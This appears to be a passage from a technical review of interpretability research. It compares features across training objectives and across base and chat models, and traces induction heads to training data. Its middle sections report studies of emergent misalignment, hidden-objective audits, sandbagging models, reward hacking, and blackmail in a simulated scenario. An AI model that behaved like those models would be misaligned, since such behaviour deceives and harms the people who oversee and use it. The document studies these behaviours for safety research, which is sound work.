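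The similarities were higher between models with the same kind of loss. They averaged 0.23 for MDLM and Dream, a diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, and 0.15 for MDLM and LLaDA, which has 8 billion. However, Zhou and colleagues measured these pairs differently from MDLM and SEDD, because the models' residual streams differ in size. They converted each latent's direction into the scores it gives to about 42,000 shared tokens, then compared those scores. Two latents that promote similar words therefore match even if their directions differ. Applying this method to MDLM and SEDD would put all three pairs on the same scale.

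Dream also resembles MDLM more closely than LLaDA does, which fits poorly with the conclusion. Dream started as Qwen2.5, a next-token model, whereas LLaDA was trained with diffusion from the beginning. If the loss mattered most, LLaDA should resemble MDLM at least as closely as Dream does.

Some of the team's other measurements don't depend on where the directions point. For each latent in layer 7 they calculated an effect size d, the difference between its average activations on the two kinds of text divided by the standard deviation. The total effect size for sentiment was 2.1 times as large in SEDD as in MDLM. For formality it was 3.4 times as large, and for topic 0.8 times. They also calculated an effective number of latents,

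(Σd)² / Σd²,

which is 10 if ten latents are equally informative and close to 1 if a single latent does nearly all the work. SEDD spread sentiment over 2.6 times as many latents as MDLM, and formality over 2.2 times as many.

Steering sentiment also worked best in different layers, 5 to 7 in MDLM and 8 to 10 in SEDD. In SEDD, layers 8 to 10 gave a swing of 91 percentage points, compared with 39 in layers 5 to 7. But in both models, most of the growth in topic features came in the first eighth of the writing process (71% in MDLM and 75% in SEDD).

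These results suggest that the loss affects how a model distributes a feature over latents and layers more than whether the model has the feature. But with only one model per loss, ordinary variation between training runs could explain the differences. The SAEs were also trained for different lengths, 80,000 steps for SEDD and 50,000 for MDLM.

### Diffusion and next-token prediction

In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) compared LLaDA and Dream with Qwen2.5. They measured how much each layer changes the residual stream, using the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after it. In LLaDA the similarity stayed above 0.95 through the first 13 layers, so these layers changed the stream little. Qwen2.5 and Dream had no such plateau. When the researchers skipped 6 of LLaDA's 32 layers, it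 kept 94% of its score on a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen2.5 kept only 42% when they skipped 4 of its 28.

Dream resembled Qwen2.5, the next-token model it started from, more than the diffusion model whose objective it shares. Goel and colleagues conclude that the earlier training had a lasting effect. If they are right, the objective a model was trained on last may not explain where its features came from. But Dream also inherited Qwen2.5's architecture, which could explain the resemblance instead. Distinguishing the two explanations would require training a model with that architecture from scratch on the diffusion objective. The measurements also describe how much whole layers change the residual stream, and two models with the same features could differ in this.

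*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares the training speed and generated text of a better-matched pair of models. One was trained to predict the next token and the other, a diffusion model, to restore hidden tokens, with the same data, optimizer, model dimensions and number of steps. Unique openings appeared in 93.4% of the diffusion model's texts and 3.3% of the next-token model's. Fitting the same probes to several such pairs would test whether a feature depends on next-token prediction, but researchers do not seem to have done this yet.

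Comparing matched models can still mislead, because changing the objective often changes other parts of training. Diffusion models learn more than next-token models from repeated passes over a small amount of text. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes this mainly to the random removal of input tokens, not to the diffusion objective itself. Next-token models did as well or better when trained with weight decay and dropout, which also randomly removes information.

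### Crosscoders

Researchers most often compare objectives by comparing a base model with its chat version. Developers train the base model to predict the next token of general text. They then train it further on example conversations, and often on ratings of its answers, to make it a helpful assistant. Because the chat model starts from the base model's weights, the same direction usually has much the same meaning in both. Their features are therefore far easier to compare than those of MDLM and SEDD.

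A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced for this purpose in 2024, is an SAE trained on both models at once. It takes the two models' activations on the same text and computes a single strength, fⱼ, for each latent j. Each latent has two directions, one for each model:

h(base) ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + a constant vector

h(chat) ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(chat) + another constant vector

In the original version, training minimizes

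|error(base)|² + |error(chat)|² + λ Σ fⱼ (|dⱼ(base)| + |dⱼ(chat)|).

The first two terms measure how badly the crosscoder reconstructs each model's activations. The last term, an L1 penalty weighted by λ, keeps most latents inactive.

If a latent helps to reconstruct only the chat model, its base direction should shrink to zero. Lindsey and colleagues therefore compared the lengths of the two directions. With their measure,

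Δ = ½ [1 + (|d(chat)| − |d(base)|) / max(|d(chat)|, |d(base)|)],

a latent scores 0.5 if both directions are equally long and 1 if the base direction has disappeared. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call a latent "chat-only" if it scores at least 0.9, which means that its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. They then showed that many such latents also exist in the base model.

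### How shared features can look new

The first error, complete shrinkage, affects features that are weaker in the base model. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model whenever it is active. Set f to 1 and λ to 0.6. For each model, the crosscoder then chooses the length b that minimizes

(s − b)² + 0.6b,

where s is the feature's true strength. The answer is s − 0.3, or 0 if that is negative. The chat direction gets a length of 0.7 and the base direction gets 0. Δ is 1, so the feature looks new even though the base model has it.

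The second error, latent decoupling, can affect a feature that is equally strong in both models. The crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent, whose two directions each have length 0.7, for a penalty of 0.6 × (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.84. It can also use two latents that are active on the same inputs, one with only a chat direction and the other with only a base direction. The penalty and reconstruction are the same in both cases, so training does not favor the shared latent. With two latents, one looks like a feature that chat training added and the other like a feature it removed. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in practice, with a cosine similarity of 1 between their directions.

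Their test for both errors, latent scaling, measures how much of a chat-only latent is present in the base model's activations. It finds the multiple β of the latent's chat contribution that best fits those activations across many inputs. Ordinary least squares gives

β(base) = Σ f (d(chat) · h(base)) / (|d(chat)|² Σ f²), summed over the inputs.

Calculating β(chat) the same way gives the ratio β(base)/β(chat). In the shrinkage example, β(base) is 0.3/0.7 and β(chat) is 1/0.7, so the ratio is 0.3, the feature's true relative strength. The table applies both tests to five simple cases.

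| Feature in the base model | Δ | Latent scaling ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Equally strong, represented by a shared latent | 0.5 | 1 |
| 30% as strong (complete shrinkage) | 1 | 0.3 |
| Equally strong, represented by a separate latent (latent decoupling) | 1 | 1 |
| Absent | 1 | 0 |
| Same direction, but active only on other inputs | 1 | 0 |

A high ratio shows that a latent is not specific to the chat model. To determine which error occurred, Minder and colleagues also fit the latent separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activations and to the reconstruction error, the part it failed to reconstruct. Complete shrinkage leaves the missing feature in the reconstruction error, whereas in latent decoupling other latents supply the feature, so it appears in the reconstruction. They count a latent as chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for the reconstruction error and below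 0.5 for the reconstruction. The thresholds are above zero because superposition can make even a new feature overlap slightly with old ones.

Changing the crosscoder's loss can prevent most of these errors. A BatchTopK crosscoder replaces the penalty on length with a fixed average number of active latents, choosing those that contribute most across a batch of text. A feature that is weak in the base model no longer has to shrink to zero, and a shared latent now has an advantage because it takes up one place instead of two.

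### What chat training changed in Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with about 100 latents active at a time. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 apparently chat-only latents, but most failed the latent scaling test. The BatchTopK crosscoder produced fewer, and most of those passed. The team also compared the 3,176 L1 latents with the same number of BatchTopK latents, chosen for the highest Δ. At every threshold they tried, more of the BatchTopK latents were specific to the chat model. They saw similar effects in Llama 3 chat models and in models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning.

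To find out what these latents do, the researchers added groups of them to the base model's activations at layer 13, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. Early in a reply, where the two models differ most, the half of the BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ removed 50% of the divergence, and the other half removed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with a high Δ did no better than the rest. Choosing the L1 crosscoder's latents by latent scaling instead worked almost as well as it did with BatchTopK, so the L1 crosscoder had found useful latents, but they were mixed with false ones.

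Neither crosscoder captured the whole difference between the models. Replacing all the latents removed 78% of the divergence early in the reply and 59% over whole replies. Over whole replies, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as the latents did. A list of chat-specific latents therefore does not fully describe what chat training changed.

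Many of the latents that passed have clear interpretations. One is active when the user says something false. Another has an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?" Of the several that concern refusal, one is active on requests for harmful instructions, while another is active on a hostile remark about French people but not on a question about how to build a bomb. Others track requests for summaries, requests for jokes, or the desired length of the answer.

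About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on the special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Using the chat model's activations at those tokens and the base model's everywhere else produced behaviour at least as close to the chat model's normal behaviour as adding the most chat-specific half of the latents did. Chat training evidently makes heavy use of these positions.

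These results don't show that chat training created the directions, because latent scaling gives the same result in the last two rows of the table. Suppose a base model has a direction that is active when a story character declines a request, and chat training makes it active at the start of the assistant's answer to a harmful question. A latent for harmful questions would have a ratio of 0, since the base model doesn't use the direction on those inputs. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one with a new pattern of activity. They also cite earlier studies in which directions that control behaviour stayed stable through fine-tuning, including one by Arditi and colleagues, who suppressed refusal by ablating a single direction.

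Adding the direction to the base model can help separate the two cases. If this produces refusals, then later layers could already use the direction before chat training. If it has no effect, the direction may be new, or chat training may have changed how later layers respond to it.

### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

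They compared GPT-4o before and after this fine-tuning. Both versions were chat models, so the comparison did not include the base model. They used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. They steered the model with each of the 1,000 latents whose activation on the test questions had risen most, then selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

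The strongest misalignment latent in "Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" is the toxic persona latent, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed such answers. Several of the other latents concern sarcasm or deliberately bad advice.

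The direction had its effect in GPT-4o before the harmful fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning did not have to create it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned the persona in pretraining because text contains many such characters. Fine-tuning then made the persona more active because representing a character who gives bad advice helps the model predict the bad advice in the new data. The persona also brings other behaviour with it, which would explain why the misalignment is so broad. On this account, the feature comes from the pretraining objective rather than from fine-tuning.

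Two other results fit the account. First, reinforcement learning also caused broad misalignment in a reasoning model. A reward is a single number that gives little information about how to behave, so learning broad misalignment from it would be easier if the model already had a suitable persona. Second, about 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove nearly all the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code, which suggests that the harmful training had made a fairly shallow change.

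However, the choice of dictionary favours this explanation, because an SAE trained on pretraining text has little opportunity to learn a direction that appears only after fine-tuning. The researchers say that longer fine-tuning might require a crosscoder instead. A latent's activation may also rise because of the subject of the new data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing each misaligned model with a model fine-tuned on harmless data on the same subject, so that changes caused only by the subject cancel out.

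*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers a stronger test of inheritance. It extracts the persona directions before any misaligned model exists and compares their effects with those of the same number of random directions. Directions fixed in advance are better candidates for a cause than directions chosen because they changed in a misaligned model, since those may only describe the result.

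Fine-tuning could also damage the model's ability to keep characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes an experiment to distinguish this damage from a shift towards one harmful character. Researchers would repeat the harmful fine-tuning with an extra training term that preserves how the base model answers questionnaires when playing many different people. If the assistant still became malicious, the damage would not be necessary for emergent misalignment.

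### The Assistant persona

Chat training also gives a model its usual character, a helpful AI assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied this character in work connected with Anthropic. They instructed three chat models to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and recorded each model's average activations during its answers. The main way in which the roles differed, according to a principal component analysis, was how closely they resembled the models' default character. The researchers define the Assistant Axis as

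average activation as the default Assistant − average activation across the other roles.

One study compared the chat version of Gemma 2 27B with its base model and found that the main dimensions along which characters vary were nearly identical in the two. The study interprets this to mean that the base model already had these dimensions before chat training. But the base model was reading answers that the chat model had written in character, so some of the similarity may come from the text itself, since a bard and a consultant use different words. Running the same text through a network with random weights would show how much of the similarity comes from the text.

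Steering provides better evidence. Lu and colleagues took the Assistant axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base models as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant made the base models describe supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, more often and religious or spiritual purposes less often. This direction could therefore already produce helpful behaviour in the base models.

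The researchers conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful human characters in the pretraining text, and that chat training later linked it to being an AI. The evidence for the pretraining origin is stronger, because steering produced the human characters directly. The later link to being an AI is inferred from the difference between the base and chat models' responses.

In the finished chat models, the axis helps keep the default character in place. Steering the models away from it made them more willing to adopt other identities, including people with invented life histories. Keeping activations along the axis from falling below a typical Assistant level reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with little effect on tests of ability.

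### Emotion concepts

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison, made at Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's activations over the stories about that emotion and subtracted the average across emotions. They also removed directions that explained much of the variation in the model's activations on emotionally neutral text.

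They then measured how active these vectors were in the base and finished models just before each began to answer as the Assistant. Activity across emotions was similar in the two models, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral questions and 0.67 on challenging ones. Post-training made vectors such as "brooding" and "reflective" more active and vectors such as "playful" and "exuberant" less active. The changes on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.90, so post-training seems to have shifted the Assistant's emotional tone in general.

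The finished model appears to have inherited a set of features that it uses differently. However, the researchers assumed that each vector kept its meaning and did not measure whether the directions had moved. If the direction for "calm" had rotated, the same probe might show lower activation even though the concept was as active as before. Extracting the vectors separately from each model and swapping them would test this.

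The vectors affect the finished model's behaviour. Steering towards "desperate" increased blackmail in a simulated scenario and also increased reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Steering towards "calm" reduced both. The vectors are not specific to the Assistant, since they are also active for emotions in a user's message or a fictional character's story. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that the vectors don't show that the model feels anything.

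### Hidden objectives

Researchers sometimes train a model to have a concealed behaviour or objective, then test whether auditors can discover it. The auditors often rely on a feature dictionary, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), made for an earlier model. *AuditBench* (2026) applies SAEs built for the chat model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to versions of that model with hidden behaviours. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) uses SAEs made for a small Gemma 3 chat model. It ranks latents both by how active they are in the altered model and by how much their activity has changed.

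Ranking features by how much they change between models can show that an existing feature has a new use. It is poorly suited to finding a new feature, because an older dictionary has no entry for it. A new feature would appear as reconstruction error, or as a mixture of older latents with misleading descriptions. *The Model Organism Lottery* argues that the results of such tests depend strongly on how researchers trained the altered model, so a feature found after one training method may not appear after another.

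*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that some latents related to errors were more active in a model trained to underperform than in its parent, but treats this as only weak evidence that the model knowingly made mistakes.

### Why a feature need not be a goal

A latent described as "deception" may track lies in the text without making the model try to deceive anyone. A next-token predictor needs to track lies to continue a crime novel, and a chat model needs to do so to recognize a fraudulent email. Similarly, a feature for reward could track whether a program has passed its tests, which helps predict what a programmer will write next. Gemma's latent for false statements is active when the user is wrong, so its activity isn't evidence that the model intends to lie.

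Steering the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona direction made it malicious, but this doesn't mean that it had a malicious goal beforehand, because steering put the model in a state that it might rarely or never reach by itself. Wang and colleagues also found that the toxic persona latent was more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems. That model scored 0% on their main test of misalignment but was more deceptive in other tests. The latent's activity was therefore a useful warning, although it did not determine which harmful behaviour would appear.

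Evidence that a model has a goal would have to show that it changes its actions to reach the same outcome. Suppose a coding model often cheats to pass tests, and researchers find a latent that they interpret as "reward". They could tell the model that, in some tasks, the grader gives points for failed tests. A model pursuing points should start making those tests fail, while a model that had only learned a habit of making tests pass should keep making them pass. But the model might also change its behavior because it is obeying the prompt, so the researchers would also need tasks in which the user clearly asks for working code and the grader gives points for something else.

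They could then ablate the latent. This would support the goal interpretation if the model stopped adjusting its actions to the scoring rule but could still explain the rule and write good code. Replacing the represented rule with another should change the model's actions to fit the new rule, while random directions of the same size should not. The effect should also hold across unfamiliar tasks and different ways of earning points. Repeating the experiment on the base model and on a model fine-tuned on harmless coding tasks would help show whether this use of the feature came from the harmful training or existed before it.

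## Tracing features to training examples and stages of training

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can show which stage of training gave a feature its present use. Researchers can also study pretraining itself by examining individual training examples and successive checkpoints. Much of this work studies induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If the tokens A B appear in a text and A appears again later, an induction head attends to the earlier B and makes B more likely as the next token. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records the preceding token at each position. That record is a feature, and the two heads are the components that write and read it.

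### Influence functions

Influence functions measure the effect of single training examples rather than of parts of the gradient. They estimate how some measurement of a model would change if an example were given slightly more weight in training.

Let R be the average training loss, L(z) the loss on example z, and f the measurement, such as the loss on a test sentence. Giving z an extra weight ε means minimizing R + εL(z) instead of R. At the original minimum the gradient of R is zero. At the new minimum, a small distance Δ away, the gradient of the whole expression is zero, which is approximately

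HΔ + ε∇L(z) = 0.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. Solving for Δ and taking the inner product with the gradient of f gives the influence of z per unit of extra weight:

I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z).

The inverse Hessian determines how far a given gradient moves each weight. Suppose a network has two weights, with a curvature of 10 for a and 0.1 for b, and the loss on z has a gradient of 1 for each. Increasing z's share of the training loss by 0.01 moves a by −0.001 and b by −0.1, because the rest of the data constrains a tightly but hardly constrains b. Without the inverse Hessian, the formula would treat the two gradients as equally important.

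The formula is impractical for a real language model. The Hessian of even a 14-million-parameter model has about 200 trillion entries. Barez and colleagues add that training rarely ends exactly at a minimum and that the Hessian often has no stable inverse. Researchers usually replace H with G + λI, where G approximates the curvature and is never negative, and λ is a small positive number, so that an inverse always exists. The result estimates how the weights would respond to z if the model's other predictions and its weights had to stay close to their present values, which may differ from what a fresh training run would produce.

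Even G is too large to store. A common approximation called EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from two small matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and one describing the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces a trillion numbers to two million. EK-FAC then uses gradients from individual examples to correct the estimated curvatures.

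Another method, TracIn, avoids the Hessian. At several checkpoints, it takes the dot product of the gradient of the test loss and the gradient of z's loss, then adds up the results, each weighted by the learning rate. Like Rofin and colleagues' method, it follows the actual training run, though only at the saved checkpoints.

### Attributing one attention head to its data

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) apply the influence formula to a single component. They compute the gradients and the Hessian over only that component's weights, and let f measure its behaviour. For an induction head, f is how strongly the head's output directly promotes the correct continuation of a repeated block of random tokens. Using random tokens keeps knowledge of particular phrases from affecting the measurement. For a previous-token head, f is the average attention to the preceding token.

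This restriction leaves out indirect effects. A document may improve an induction head by improving the previous-token head it relies on, and the induction head's score would not include that improvement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that adding up influence along the whole path would make the two effects impossible to separate.

They tested the method on Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. In the smallest, the induction head developed mainly between steps 1,200 and 2,000. They scored the roughly one million examples from steps 1,000 to 1,999 and picked the 100,000 with the highest influence. They then retrained the model, either ignoring the gradients from those examples or inserting extra copies of them at step 900. In the control runs, they did the same with randomly chosen examples.

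Removing the high-influence examples delayed or weakened the heads at all four sizes, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Removing random examples had a negligible effect. Removing or duplicating the high-influence examples for previous-token heads had the same effects on those heads.

Many of the top examples were highly repetitive, including LaTeX (a format for typesetting mathematics), XML files with long strings of encoded data, database rows, and apparent garbage such as "Aczg" repeated. Repeated short phrases don't fully explain the effect. Chen and colleagues built a stricter control from text with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, matched for subject area and other properties, and it sped up the heads' formation less than the selected examples did.

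The structure of the text seems to matter more than its content. The team had a language model describe the patterns in the smallest model's top 2,000 examples and write programs to generate new text with them. Adding this text raised induction scores by 10–16% at the end of the training interval. For the 160-million-parameter model, text based on the smallest model's top examples raised the score from 0.508 to 0.558, while text based on the larger model's own top examples raised it only to 0.521.

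There is much less evidence for larger models and for SAE features. Chen and colleagues scored examples for OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but retraining required too much compute, so they only inspected the top examples. For SAEs, they show a few top examples for two latents in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, one for LaTeX and one for line breaks. A search for text that activates the LaTeX latent would probably find similar examples, and they did not retrain without the top examples. The method they outline for SAE features also restricts the calculation to the SAE's own weights, so the scores would describe what shaped the SAE rather than what shaped the language model.

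### Influential examples that the head can do without

The top 10% of examples accounted for up to half of the total influence. Yet when Chen and colleagues masked the gradients of a random 95% of examples in the smallest model, its induction score still rose substantially. The heads also eventually reached similar scores whether they removed or duplicated the influential examples.

These results are consistent if many examples provide the same kind of signal. If the top 10% of examples provide half of it, removing them leaves the other half, so the head forms later. A random 5% of the data contains the same mixture of repetitive and ordinary text as the whole. Pythia's optimizer, Adam, adjusts its steps to the size of recent gradients, so masking most of a batch mainly makes the updates noisier rather than 20 times smaller.

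Models trained without the high-influence examples caught up, so Chen and colleagues' claim that these examples are necessary for the head is too strong. In Hall's terms, the examples helped produce the head, but the head did not depend on them.

The sudden rise in the induction score also didn't come from an unusual batch of data. High-influence examples occurred evenly throughout the training window, and examples from earlier or later steps could replace those from the middle of the rise. Chen and colleagues conclude that the signal accumulates steadily until the head forms. According to Barez and colleagues, controlled experiments showed that a sharp change in a model's performance can also result from many heads that each improve gradually.

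### Susceptibilities

Singular learning theory studies how a model's loss changes in the region around its trained weights. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, use it to connect components with patterns in the data. They vary the weights of one attention head at random, favouring variations that keep the loss low, and record the increase in the model's overall loss, φ. For a token y in context x, they also record its own loss, ℓ, and subtract the average loss L. The head's susceptibility to that token is

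χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where Cov is the covariance across the variations. A negative χ means that changes which damage the model overall make this token especially hard to predict, so the head normally helps to predict it. A positive χ suggests that the head works against it. Formally, χ describes how the average of φ would respond if the token became slightly more common in the data. One form of influence function is the special case in which φ is the loss on a test example.

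Baker and colleagues measured susceptibilities for the 16 heads of a 3-million-parameter model and ran a principal component analysis on them. The first component, which explained over 95% of the variation in each layer, mostly separated the beginnings of words from their ends. The second component explained under 2%, but it separated the heads of the known induction circuit from the other heads. It also separated repeated sequences from word endings. The same split between heads appeared in all four training runs.

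Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used this component to choose tokens for a training experiment. They trained the same small model from scratch, multiplying the loss on tokens that continue repeated sequences by 0, 1, 2 or 4. With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. Weights of 2 and 4 made them form sooner, and models with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads instead of one or two.

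This is consistent with the finding that a head can develop with 95% of the data masked. A random mask leaves some repeated sequences in place, while Wang and Murfet removed the credit for predicting nearly all of them throughout training. Their experiment also tests the role of the objective more directly than deleting documents does. The model still read the repeated text and could use it as context, but it gained nothing from predicting the repetition. Induction heads therefore seem to form because of the loss on those tokens, at least in this model.

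It's less clear how well susceptibilities work in larger models. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) identifies 510 interpretable clusters of tokens in the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. About half of them match SAE features from a different model, the 70-million-parameter Pythia. A match across two methods and two models makes it less likely that the pattern is an artifact of either method. But part of the match could come from the text itself, since SAEs find token patterns in random networks too.

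The sampling can also be unreliable. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that a standard sampling procedure moved the weights of Pythia-1B by several times their own size and changed its predictions, so the samples no longer described the region around the trained model. Ji, Wang and Sun instead measured the curvature of the loss around each of 144 components at 154 checkpoints, and compared it with how much ablating that component affected performance on a bracket-matching task. Changes in the two measures had a median rank correlation of 0.51, but mostly because both changed across the whole model at the same time. This curvature can therefore help to date a change, but it is less useful for finding the component responsible.

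### Crosscoders across checkpoints

Following a feature through training requires recognizing it at different checkpoints, even if its direction has changed. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2026) does this with crosscoders trained on two or three checkpoints of one model, so that each latent has one direction per checkpoint.

They studied three models with about 1 billion parameters: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. The task was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. They chose checkpoints by looking for jumps in accuracy and changes in a middle layer's activations. Pythia's accuracy was about 50% (chance) after 128 million tokens of training and over 90% after 4 billion. It learned agreement with irregular plurals by about 1 billion tokens, before it could handle sentences with a distracting clause between subject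 and verb.

A latent's indirect effect (IE) at a checkpoint is how much its removal shifts the prediction towards the wrong verb:

IE = change in [log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb)].

Bayazit and colleagues estimate this from gradients, because removing every latent separately would take too long. The relative indirect effect is the share of a latent's total effect that falls at one checkpoint c:

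RelIE(c) = |IE(c)| / Σ |IE|, summed over the checkpoints.

If the effects are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, the shares are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The table shows some of the latents found in Pythia.

| What activates the latent | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
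| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Latents for particular words and word pieces were important early in training, and latents for grammatical categories became important later. This change continued after accuracy levelled off at 4 billion tokens. In BLOOM, some early latents responded to only one language, such as a latent for English main verbs. By the end of training, more of the important latents were shared between languages, especially languages written in the Latin alphabet. Hindi shared mainly punctuation latents with the other languages.

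The dates are coarse because a latent that first matters at 4 billion tokens could have formed at any time after 1 billion. RelIE also discards the sign and size of an effect. A latent that slightly helps at one checkpoint and slightly harms at another gets the same shares as one that helps greatly at both.

The crosscoder itself can make a feature seem to appear or disappear during training when it hasn't. Bayazit and colleagues give the original crosscoder loss, with an L1 penalty, which Minder and colleagues showed can shrink a weak feature's direction to zero or split a shared feature into two latents. If a latent has no direction at a checkpoint, removing it there does nothing, so its RelIE is also zero. A feature that matters equally at two checkpoints could therefore look like one feature that disappears and another that replaces it. The early word-piece latents also resemble those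 that SAEs find in random networks. Including the untrained model among the checkpoints would show whether these latents need any training.

Barez and colleagues cite other studies, by Ge and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, that support this general order. In these studies, features for single tokens form before abstract ones, and individual features begin as noisy activations before they acquire a clear meaning. The features' directions keep drifting for some time afterwards. The parts of the network that perform a task can also change while the ability stays the same, and some induction heads later take on a different role. The version of a feature in the finished model therefore does not always originate when the feature first appears.

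### Whether the objective required the feature

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined over 1,400 checkpoints of transformers and two other kinds of language model, Mamba and RWKV. In all of them, predictions first resembled the frequencies of single words, then those of word pairs, then those of longer sequences. The order therefore doesn't depend on the transformer architecture. It could come from the training objective or from the statistics of the language, and the study can't separate the two because every model learned to predict the next token of mostly English text. The study also covers only the models' outputs, and two models with the same outputs may have different features.

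Wang and Murfet give a clear example of a training objective that does not determine which mechanism a model learns. They trained small transformers to judge whether sequences of parentheses were correctly nested, but left out every sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, such as "))((". A model could therefore get every training example right by checking the nesting or by only counting the parentheses. On the omitted sequences, a model that checks the nesting scores close to 1, while a model that counts scores close to 0.

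With the original data, 100 models averaged 0.31, and most of them counted. The team used susceptibilities to find examples they expected to favour one rule over the other. When they added sequences that were nested except for extra closing parentheses at the end, all 100 models counted and the average fell to 0.004. Adding sequences with almost equal counts raised the average to 0.50. Both rules give the same answer on every added example, so the data changed which mechanism formed without making either rule more accurate in training. The theory predicted the direction of both shifts, although in the second case the measured change in the loss landscape differed from the one the team had intended.

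Altering the data can also affect a head and a behaviour separately. Chen and colleagues found that in-context learning, measured by how much better a model predicts late tokens in a text than early ones, improved and worsened along with the induction heads. They take this as direct causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning, but they don't rule out that repetitive text could also improve it through other components.

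In an earlier experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture instead. They built information about the previous token into the attention step, so that an induction circuit could form in one layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it sooner. The next-token loss also rewards copying in ordinary one-layer models, but the circuit cannot form in them.

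Even a complete list of the training examples that influenced the previous-token feature would leave its origin uncertain. Knowing the previous token helps a model predict the next one directly, because some words often follow a particular pair. It also helps an induction head later in the text, much as a model in the Conditioned Majority task marks tokens that follow an A for later use. A page of repetitive XML could strengthen the feature in both ways. Researchers could split each example's gradient into direct, pre-cached and shared parts before calculating its influence, which would show how much each part contributed. Myopic training on the same pages would test whether the feature needs the pre-cached part.
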